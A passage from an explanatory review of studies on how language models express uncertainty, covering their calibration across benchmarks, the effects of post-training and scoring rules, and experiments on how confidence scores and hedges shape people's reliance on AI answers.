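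So someone who knew how often GPT-4o was right when it said "fairly certain" on medical questions could not safely assume the same accuracy in law. The accuracy of answers given with a phrase mostly followed the difficulty of the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two. The models seem to have kept using the same phrases on harder questions instead of switching to weaker ones. Phrases that reliably marked a wrong answer were also rare. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a reasonably common phrase with an accuracy below 10%.

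*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* repeated the exercise in May 2026 with newer models, using model confidence instead of accuracy. It covered 13 models and 11 datasets, with a system prompt to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the confidence usually associated with a phrase and the model's actual confidence in new sentences containing it.

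| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's low error, which makes it look best, is partly an artefact of how little the confidence levels behind its various phrases differed. Their standard deviation was only 8% of their mean, and phrases are easy to translate into numbers when they all translate into nearly the same one. The label that reads 0.6 on every answer has the same failing.

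Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently from one dataset to another. GPT-5's rankings had an average correlation of 0.83. But the rankings included a plain statement, with no hedge, as one of the phrases. Without it, the average correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, although it hardly changed for one much smaller Qwen model. The lower figures are closer to the average correlation of 0.21 that Liu, Zong and colleagues found. For most of these models, the presence of a hedge is therefore a more dependable signal than the choice of hedge.

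### "Very likely" and other phrases

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how much confidence individual phrases convey for people and for GPT-4o. For people, they combined earlier psychological studies of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. For GPT-4o, they collected answers to science questions and calculated which confidence value for each phrase best predicted whether the answers were right.

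| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The right-hand column shows how often GPT-4o's answers were correct, not how the model interprets "very likely", so it doesn't show that the model gives the phrase an unusual meaning. If a colleague says "very likely" and is right about a third of the time, I conclude that she is overconfident rather than that she has her own definition of the phrase.

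The individual values are unreliable too. A value of zero for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o is always wrong when it uses the word, which is hard to believe. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all received exactly 0.355, which suggests that the researchers had too few examples to tell them apart. The table is good evidence that readers will often be misled if they interpret GPT-4o's phrases as they would a person's, but it doesn't reliably show how much any one phrase misleads. Readers can also end up trusting an answer too little, since by the table's values "I think" would make them slightly too doubtful.

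The values people assign to expressions of certainty can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. Duan and colleagues tested them on eight combinations of model and dataset, and they did clearly better than chance in seven. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUC was 0.41, meaning that answers that sounded surer were less likely to be right.

### The newest models

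Most of the models above are at least a year old. For the newest ones, researchers have mostly measured confidence percentages and refusals, which are easier to score than hedges.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) required leading models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. One test was a short quiz on reading values from pictures of charts.

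| Model | Average confidence | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9 | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6 | 95.1% | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7 | 94.1% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9 | 96.1% | −6.2 |
| Fable 5 | 89.3 | 97.1% | −7.8 |

Four of the six models were less confident than they should have been, and GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated. But on harder questions about invented financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol again gave an average confidence of about 98 and was right only about 82% of the time. Fable 5, which was underconfident about charts, was close to calibrated on those documents. So a single test can't show that a model is well calibrated, because the questions may just happen to be about as hard as the model's usual confidence implies.

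These are small tests by one author at a company, with 34 underlying questions in the quiz and 41 in the document test. Sánchez also found that several conclusions from the document test depended on how the automatic grader marked answers.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. They scored the stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% should get 0.1875.

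Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score among the models, 0.103. The single human volunteer, who had a minute per question, got 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Five models did worse than the guesser, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it gets 0.21, which is worse than the guesser. A perfectly calibrated model's expected score is at worst 0.25, so Flash-Lite's result does show miscalibration. Most of it came from overconfidence about spatial puzzles and about the exact words of well-known books.

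Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident, with average confidence below its accuracy on all four types of question. Several other strong models gave 25% confidence on questions that the researchers had designed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, but were right much more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses, but it did more harm than overconfidence to the novice in the earlier example, who could not check answers.

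There is some evidence that models are improving between generations. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models judged whether a text was faithful to its source. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave verdicts that fitted their stated confidence better than their predecessors' verdicts did. This shows only that the verdict and the confidence number were more consistent with each other, and both could still be wrong.

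The most alarming figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that, at launch, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces newer results from February 2026, which put the error at 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. These errors are probably much higher than users would see in practice, because several leading models had to get a question wrong before it could enter the exam. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case confident, correct answers are marked as mistakes.

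### Saying "I don't know"

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that deducts marks for wrong answers and leaves the score unchanged for refusals. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In November 2025, the company that runs the test reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

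By October 2026, the leader in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, although the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

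Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the company's description implies, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered the other 10%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

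Argon was not among the top three by net score, although it sounds far safer. By the same arithmetic, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. It may know less than Fable 5.1, or it may withhold answers that would have been right. The hallucination rate can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it leaves out correct answers. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. That model must have declined almost every question it didn't get right, and a model that declined every question would have an even lower rate.

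### What post-training changes

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It does best when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often that continuation occurs, so this stage encourages calibrated probabilities. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. If one answer earns more reward than the others, this stage encourages the model to give it a higher probability, even when the original probability was about right.

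OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the pre-trained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but the match was much weaker after post-training. The result is old and covers only one model. It also compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, so it doesn't show whether post-training separates a model's words from its confidence.

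Measurements by Liu, Yona and colleagues conflict on whether post-training pulls models' words away from their confidence. They compared two pre-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the assistants built from them. Without special instructions, the assistants had slightly higher faithfulness scores than the pre-trained models, at 0.51 compared with 0.45 for Qwen and 0.52 compared with 0.47 for Llama. But all four scores are close to what a model would get by always sounding certain, so the differences may not mean much. For Llama, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence across datasets fell from 0.65 before post-training to −0.09 after it.

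Tulu 3's developers released versions of the models from successive stages of post-training, so the stages can be compared. The models are trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can verify as correct.

| Tulu 3 8B, after | Faithfulness, question only | Faithfulness, best instructions | Correlation of words and confidence |
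|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Preference training | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Rewards for verified answers | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu, Yona and colleagues say that faithfulness increases from stage to stage, but it does so only when the model receives the best instructions, and only by one or two hundredths at a time. The fall in the correlation at the preference stage is much larger, and it fits the idea that learning from preferences makes a model's wording less informative. One small model is not enough to establish this, and the correlation compares dataset averages rather than single answers.

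### Raters who prefer assertive answers

Preference training could have this effect if human raters prefer assertive text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot can therefore learn the raters' preference for confident answers without anyone intending it.

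In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive answers were and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. They had only preliminary evidence that training on human ratings makes a chatbot more assertive.

Zhou and colleagues found that readers relied on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones. The models they examined rarely hedged unless prompted to, even when wrong. When the researchers asked the models to express their confidence, nearly half of the confident-sounding answers were wrong. In the human preference data used for training, raters tended to prefer text that didn't express uncertainty.

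That last finding is observational. Raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were also vaguer or less useful, in which case removing the hedges would not have made raters like them more.

Leng and colleagues came closer to a causal test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. When they changed the reward to counteract this bias, the trained models became less overconfident. Biased rewards can therefore cause overconfidence in the percentages that models give. It is reasonable to infer that they also explain the absence of hedges in everyday answers, but the experiment doesn't show this. Biased rewards are now commonly accepted as a cause of overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, lists them as one without testing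 the claim.

### Marking that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers put language models in the same position as students who lose nothing for a wrong answer and so learn to answer every question.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model should guess, and it should do so however small its chance, as long as the chance is not zero. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guess earns

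$$0.3\times 1-0.7\times 3=-1.8$$

points on average, so the model should decline. With this penalty, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above 75%. With a penalty of 1 point, as AA-Omniscience appears to use, it pays above 50%.

Kalai and colleagues generalized the first result by proving that abstaining is never the best response under any right-or-wrong marking that gives no credit for it. They also reviewed the tests on influential leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty. They did not train one model under each kind of marking and compare them. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by leaderboard score will tend to keep the version that guesses, but how much this has shaped actual chatbots has to be inferred.

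The argument also doesn't explain why models' guesses sound like knowledge. Right-or-wrong marking encourages a model to answer when it should decline, but it doesn't encourage the model to drop the hedge, because "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Nouakchott" earn the same point. The confident wording needs another explanation, such as raters' preference for assertive text.

Developers often train models to reason step by step by rewarding only correct final answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training often makes calibration worse and leads to more wrong answers on other kinds of problem. The researchers had their models state a confidence after reasoning, and added a Brier score to the reward. In this scheme, an answer gets 1 if right or 0 if wrong, minus the squared gap between that result and the stated confidence. A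 guess with a 30% chance of being right then gets an average reward of 0.09 if the stated confidence is 30%, and −0.4 if it is 100%. Without the Brier score, the average is 0.3 in both cases. The models trained with the added score became better calibrated without losing accuracy, which is good evidence that rewarding only correct answers contributed to the poor calibration.

None of these causes would make a model underconfident, so they cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.6 understated its chances, or why four models did so on the chart quiz. Some developers may have overcorrected, but that is a guess. The marking example shows how this could happen. With a penalty of 3 points, a model with a 70% chance of being right should say "I don't know". Because a single penalty sets the same threshold for all readers, the model would withhold its answer even from a reader who cannot look it up and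 would be right only 60% of the time on her own. She would have been better off hearing the answer, while a reader who is right 80% of the time loses nothing by the refusal.

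## Experiments with displayed confidence scores

A percentage beside an answer is the easiest expression of certainty to manipulate in an experiment. Adding a hedge to a sentence may also make it longer, politer or vaguer, and readers may react to any of these changes. With a percentage, researchers can change "60%" to "80%" and leave the question, the answer and the rest of the screen unchanged. If they randomly assign participants to see one number or the other, a clear difference in how the two groups use the answers must come from the number.

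Early studies mostly tested whether accurate confidence scores help people. In one, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), as described by Fregosi and colleagues, participants were more likely to trust recommendations with scores above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%. This is sensible if the scores are well calibrated, as such studies typically assumed. Even then, following the scores may not improve decisions. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) notes that in several studies people relied on the AI more when its confidence was higher, but their final decisions were no better.

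### Shifting the average score

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the scores are too high or too low. They asked 126 people recruited online to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice with a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. They practised on ten photographs, filled in a survey, and judged 30 more without learning which answers were right.

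The "AI" was a script that was right on 70% of the photographs. Three random groups of 42 people saw average confidence scores of 60%, 70% or 80%, with individual scores varying by up to 15 points around the average. The script was only slightly more accurate than people working without it, who were right about 65% of the time.

| | Average score 60% | Average score 70% | Average score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
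| Adopted the AI's answer | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Switched to its answer when it was wrong | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Did not switch to its answer when it was right | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy from first to final answer | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

People shown overconfident scores accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, and people shown underconfident scores accepted fewer of its right answers. Both groups improved less in accuracy than the group shown scores that matched the AI's record.

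The "disuse rate" in the third row seems to include participants who already had the right answer and had nothing to switch to, so it probably overstates how often people rejected the AI's right answers. The paper defines the rate loosely, as the percentage of tasks in which the participant did not switch to the AI's correct answer. The figures in the table are consistent with one another if the second row is a share of all the photographs on which the AI was wrong, the third is a share of all those on which it was right, and the first covers only photographs on which the participant initially disagreed with the AI.

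A rough correction makes the effect of underconfidence look much larger. If participants were initially right on 65% of the photographs that the AI got right, they needed its help on the other 35%. With calibrated scores, they switched to the right answer on 27% of all the photographs the AI got right, or about three-quarters of those where they needed help. With underconfident scores, they switched on only 17%, or just under half of those where they needed help. The share of useful advice they rejected therefore rose from about 23% to 52%, although the published rate rose by only ten points.

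More surprisingly, neither kind of mismatch had the expected benefit. Overconfident scores should make people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, but the share of right answers they accepted didn't change. They may have had little room to improve, since the calibrated group already accepted most of the right answers it needed. It is harder to explain why underconfident scores did not protect people from wrong answers. These scores reduced switches to right answers by more than a third but barely changed switches to wrong ones. The AI gave each participant only nine wrong answers, so the estimate is imprecise, but a proportionally similar drop would probably have been visible.

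Li and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out how the scores affected accuracy. This method divides the difference between two groups into parts explained by other measured variables and a remainder. Accuracy rose 4.7 points less in the group with the overconfident AI than in the calibrated group. The analysis attributes a loss of 6.2 points to switching to wrong answers and a gain of 2.9 points to adopting more answers in general. The remaining loss of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. With the underconfident AI, accuracy rose 5.4 points less than in the calibrated group. The analysis attributes a loss of 9.1 points to failing to switch to right answers and a gain of 3.2 points to adopting fewer answers in general, with a remaining gain of 0.5 points.

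The paper concludes that over-reliance and under-reliance fully account for the lost accuracy. This is close to true by definition, because a person's accuracy can change only if she changes some of her answers, and the measures of reliance count those changes. The analysis is useful for showing how much accuracy was lost to each, but it isn't separate evidence about why people changed their answers.

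When asked, only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified the problem with its confidence scores, and most thought the confidence was appropriate. Participants had little chance of noticing the problem because they could compare the AI's answers only with their own guesses.

The three groups also reported similar trust in the AI's predictions, averaging 5.0, 5.2 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale, a difference consistent with chance. Yet adoption ranged from 40% to 70%, so a researcher who relied on the questionnaire would have concluded that the scores made no difference.

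### Telling people about the mismatch

According to the theory, readers who know that an AI's scores are ten points too high can subtract ten points and lose nothing. Li and colleagues gave 126 new participants this chance in a second experiment.

Before the practice photographs, participants received a statement of whether their AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an example to explain the term. They then learned the right answer after each practice photograph and, at the end, how accurate they and the AI had been. They again received no feedback on the 30 main photographs.

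| | Average score 60% | Average score 70% | Average score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's answer | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Switched to its answer when it was wrong | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Did not switch to its answer when it was right | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from first to final answer | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

About three-quarters of participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI switched to fewer wrong answers than their counterparts in the first experiment, but they also switched to fewer right ones, and their accuracy gain was not clearly larger. Those with the underconfident AI behaved much like their counterparts in the first experiment. Comparisons between the experiments are weaker than those within them because participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. Within the second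 experiment, both miscalibrated groups still gained clearly less accuracy than the calibrated group.

The wording of the statement may have led people using the overconfident AI to overcorrect. Its example was an AI that displays 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points, when the real gap was 10. Anyone who applied the example literally would have read a score of 80% as 60%, when the AI was right 70% of the time.

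That explanation fails for the underconfident AI. The example given to that group was an AI that is right 90% of the time when it displays 70% confidence. Participants who applied the example literally would have read 60% as 80% and adopted more answers than the calibrated group did. Instead they adopted fewer, 45% compared with 59%. They also trusted the AI's predictions less, rating their trust at an average of 4.4 out of 7 compared with 5.0, although they had just learned that the AI was right on seven of the ten practice photographs.

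Participants seem to have treated an AI whose confidence scores didn't match its accuracy as a less accurate AI. Li and colleagues suggest that people expect of AI what they expect of colleagues, among whom overconfidence can look like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. Participants learned that the scores were wrong but didn't learn how to use them, so the prediction that informed readers would adjust the numbers was too optimistic.

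### Mismatching labels one answer at a time

Moving every score up or down by ten points doesn't change their order, so it harms calibration but not discrimination. Fregosi and colleagues varied something closer to discrimination by giving some right answers low confidence and some wrong answers high confidence.

In an experiment published in March 2026, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, with an Italian phrase giving its confidence as high, medium or low. They could then change their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. People in a pilot study had answered only about 26% correctly, not much better than guessing.

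On eight puzzles, the label matched the answer, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five the AI expressed medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between first and final answers when the labels matched (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points when they did not (0 to 4).

The study also measured the two kinds of mistake separately. Its measure of automation bias covers people who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI, and compares how often they gave up their answer with how often they ended up right. Its measure of conservatism bias covers people who started with a wrong answer and then saw a right one, and compares how often they stayed wrong with how often they corrected themselves. For both measures, a value of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common,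 and higher values are worse.

| AI's confidence label | Automation bias (95% interval) | Conservatism bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the answer | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) | 0.54 (0.45–0.66) |
| Did not match the answer | 0.46 (0.34–0.62) | 6.29 (4.98–7.95) |
| High | 0.46 (0.34–0.62) | 0.53 (0.44–0.65) |
| Medium | 0.07 (0.05–0.12) | 1.44 (1.11–1.86) |
| Low | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) | 5.96 (4.73–7.51) |

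If we read these values as plain odds, people gave up a right answer about 32% of the time when the AI's wrong answer carried high confidence, and about 12% of the time when it carried low confidence. They failed to benefit from the AI's right answer about 86% of the time when the AI's confidence was low, and 35% when it was high. These percentages are only a guide, because the paper calls its measures odds ratios and its formula divides one set of odds by another. But under-reliance was clearly the larger problem, and it also had more opportunity to occur because most people started with a wrong answer.

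The first two rows of the table largely repeat the high and low rows. A wrong answer labeled high confidence is always a mismatch, so automation bias has the same value for mismatched labels as for high ones. A right answer labeled low confidence is also always a mismatch, and the values for conservatism bias are nearly the same. The experiment therefore found one effect, that people followed answers with high confidence and ignored answers with low confidence. This explains the difference in accuracy, since people who go by the labels do well when the labels are right and badly when they are reversed.

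Participants who took low confidence at face value would have rejected these right answers even if they noticed nothing odd about the advice. There is therefore no need for Fregosi and colleagues' suggestion that participants may have stuck to their first answers because they noticed subtle inconsistencies in the mismatched advice. Participants also didn't seem to realise how uninformative the labels were. With eight matches and seven mismatches, a label was almost as likely to be misleading as accurate, so the best policy would have been to ignore it.

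Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when the confidence label matched, at 2.21 on a four-point scale compared with 2.09 when it didn't. They may have sensed the mismatches, or they may just have recognised good solutions. Whether the label showed high or low confidence made a bigger difference, with ratings of 2.48 for high and 1.87 for low.

The design has a weakness that the experiment with city photographs avoids. Each puzzle came with the same answer and confidence label for every participant, and the order never changed. Because the labels weren't varied at random between participants, the puzzles with matched labels may have differed from the others in some other way. One result hints at this. Medium confidence should tempt people to give up a right answer more than low confidence does, but the measured bias was lower for medium confidence, at 0.07 compared with 0.14.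 Differences between the puzzles could also have affected the gains of 20 and 2 points. They seem unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gap, but the gap may not measure the effect of the labels alone.

That gap also can't be compared directly with the roughly five points that participants lost in the photograph experiment, because one experiment moved scores by ten points while the other reversed them completely on a third of the questions. The two results therefore don't show that poor discrimination is about four times as harmful as poor calibration.

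### The user's own confidence

Suppose a woman is right 60% of the time on a type of question but believes she is right 80% of the time. An AI gives her a different answer with an accurate confidence score of 70%. She will keep her own answer and be right 60% of the time instead of 70%. Better calibration of the AI's score can't help her, because the error is in her estimate of her own accuracy.

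In three experiments by Ma and colleagues, participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, to judge whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their own answer and their confidence in it before they saw the AI's answer. The AI's confidence scores were well calibrated by design. They averaged 60% on ten cases, of which the AI got six right, and 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right.

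In the first experiment, with 94 people, those whose own confidence was less well calibrated tended both to over-rely on the AI more (a correlation of 0.34) and to under-rely on it more (0.40). This fits the idea that people who misjudge themselves rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. But the experiment measured reliance by counting wrong final answers, including answers participants had already given before seeing the AI's. People who were bad at the task and didn't know it would therefore score badly on every measure, even if their confidence had no effect on how they used the advice.

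About half the participants saw the AI's answers without scores. Compared with them, people who saw scores showed less over-reliance but more under-reliance, with no clear difference in accuracy. So even a well-calibrated score had a drawback. If people take a bare answer as close to certain, as readers of plain statements in Zhou and colleagues' study seemed to, then adding any realistic percentage makes the answer seem less certain, whether it is right or wrong.

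The second experiment tested ways to improve people's judgement of themselves. In it, 241 participants made the same predictions without an AI. Their confidence became better calibrated if they had to think of reasons they might be wrong, or if they first practised on 20 cases and saw after each one whether their confidence had been justified. Betting virtual coins on their answers did not clearly help. Participants who did none of these exercises had the worst-calibrated confidence, yet they rated it as more appropriate than the two improved groups rated theirs. So the people who most need to correct their self-confidence may see no reason to do so.

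In the third experiment, 57 people received the practice with feedback and 60 did not, and then all of them used the AI with its scores visible. When trained participants disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. Their under-reliance fell and their final decisions improved, but their over-reliance did not fall.

Because participants were randomly assigned to the training, this is stronger evidence than the correlations. But some of the improvement may have come from being better at guessing incomes rather than from better self-confidence. The trained group had seen the right answers to 20 extra cases, and in the second experiment the same training made people more accurate even without AI.

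In a later experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) found that users' self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. If an overconfident AI makes users surer of themselves, they may resist its wrong answers a little more, but they will also resist its right ones and be too sure of whatever they finally choose. An underconfident AI could make users doubt correct answers they had reached themselves.

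Letting an AI do part of the work may also weaken people's judgement of their own performance. Cheatle and Banks (2026) found in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* that cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, made people worse at judging their own accuracy. Generative AI, which writes text instead of choosing among a few options, may also make it harder for people to see what they have missed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that participants who chose to use the AI's advice gave more detailed responses but did not check it thoroughly and left out key information.

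### When exaggeration improves decisions

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) make a serious argument against honest scores in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They found that people could make better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than its accuracy justified. They argue that designers should choose scores according to how people use them, since people do not treat confidence as a statistician would.

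The researchers first measured how people respond to honest scores. Each participant answered 32 questions of one of four kinds by moving a pointer along a scale between two options. They then saw the AI's answer marked on the scale and could move their pointer. They knew the advice was right about 80% of the time. The "AI" was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which the researchers used because it tended to be less confident on harder questions. Its calibration error was 0.074, so its confidence was roughly accurate.

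| Task | Right before advice | Right after honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the period of a painting | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Naming the city in a photograph | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Guessing income from census data | 70.1% | 73.6% |

Participants would have done better on every task if they had simply adopted the AI's answer each time. They moved their pointers on only about half the questions. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find the display that should lead to the most accurate final answers. The method replaces the AI's confidence with

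$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

Here A is the AI's original confidence converted to log-odds, which are positive if the AI favours one option and negative if it favours the other. If α is 1 and β is 0, the display shows the AI's original confidence. Raising β increases the lowest confidence that the AI can show, and raising α makes the displayed confidence rise faster as the AI becomes surer. With both set to 1, an original confidence of 60% becomes about 80%, and 90% becomes about 96%. The AI still recommends the same option, and its surer answers still look surer. When the researchers tried exaggerated advice on new participants, final answers improved.

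Different starting positions may explain why this result seems to contradict the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, in which raising the average score by ten points made people less accurate. Participants in the earlier study were less accurate than the AI and remained below its 80% accuracy with honest scores, so they had plenty to gain by following it more. In the later photograph experiment, people were right 65% of the time alone and gained about 12 points with calibrated scores, which would bring them to about 77%, compared with 70% for the AI. They were already combining its answers with their own knowledge well enough to beat it, so extra pressure to follow it could easily make them less accurate.

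The theory can explain both results if people discount what an AI tells them. Suppose a woman who is right 70% of the time halves the distance between any score and 50%. If the AI is right 80% of the time and shows 80%, she reads the score as 65% and keeps her own answer. If it shows 95% instead, she reads 72.5% and adopts its answer, so the exaggeration offsets her discounting and her accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. An expert who is right 85% of the time and takes scores at face value would keep her own answer if the AI showed 80% but switch if it showed 95%, and her accuracy would fall to 80%. The same exaggeration therefore helps a person who trusts the AI too little and harms one who already knows when to ignore it.

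This kind of exaggeration still shows higher confidence for the answers the AI is surer of. The mismatches that Fregosi and colleagues tested showed higher confidence for wrong answers than for right ones, so following the labels led people away from the truth. They say distorted confidence may be a useful nudge in simple settings, but warn that it can make decisions worse when users cannot see the mismatch. The simple setting seems to matter a good deal, because a designer who wants to exaggerate safely has to know how accurate the users are and how much they discount the scores. That is feasible for one group answering 32 questions but much harder for a product that strangers use for all kinds of questions.

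Exaggerating an AI's confidence may also work only if users don't know about it. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead people, and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. In the second photograph experiment, people who knew that their AI was overconfident adopted its answers 46% of the time, compared with 59% for those with a calibrated AI of the same accuracy. If users of an exaggerating AI reacted the same way, they would follow it less often than they would a calibrated one.

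## Experiments with wording, length and explanations

Chatbots rarely put a percentage beside an answer, so most readers have to judge from the text how likely it is to be right.

### Judging answers by ordinary explanations

Steyvers and colleagues showed each of 301 people in the United States one language model's answers to 40 questions and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the model's own probabilities.

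In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations that the models gave when simply asked to explain their answers. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better than others at spotting wrong answers.

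The true gap may be a little smaller. Under the formula that Steyvers and colleagues print, a reader who gives 90% to both a right answer and a wrong one gets no credit for that pair. This lowers readers' scores more than the model's, because people like round numbers and a model's probabilities rarely tie.

There was also a calibration gap between readers' confidence and the models' own probabilities. Calibration error was 0.26 for readers and 0.10 for the model with GPT-3.5, and 0.29 and 0.15 with PaLM 2. Most of the readers' error came from overestimating the models' accuracy. For GPT-4o mini the gap was small, with errors of 0.17 for readers and 0.14 for the model.

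UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, went a little too far in announcing that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. The researchers chose questions that covered all levels of model confidence about equally, which made some of the models less accurate than usual. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident even if the explanations had not misled them. But the choice of questions lowered PaLM 2's accuracy only from 51% to 50%, and its readers were the worst calibrated.

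### Hedges and length

In the second experiment, the other 179 participants saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty with three lengths. The models wrote that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and added a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, while the bare statements had a median of nine. Each question appeared about equally often in each style, so differences between questions can't explain the results.

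Readers responded strongly to the hedges. For all three models, their estimates were lowest for "not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure".

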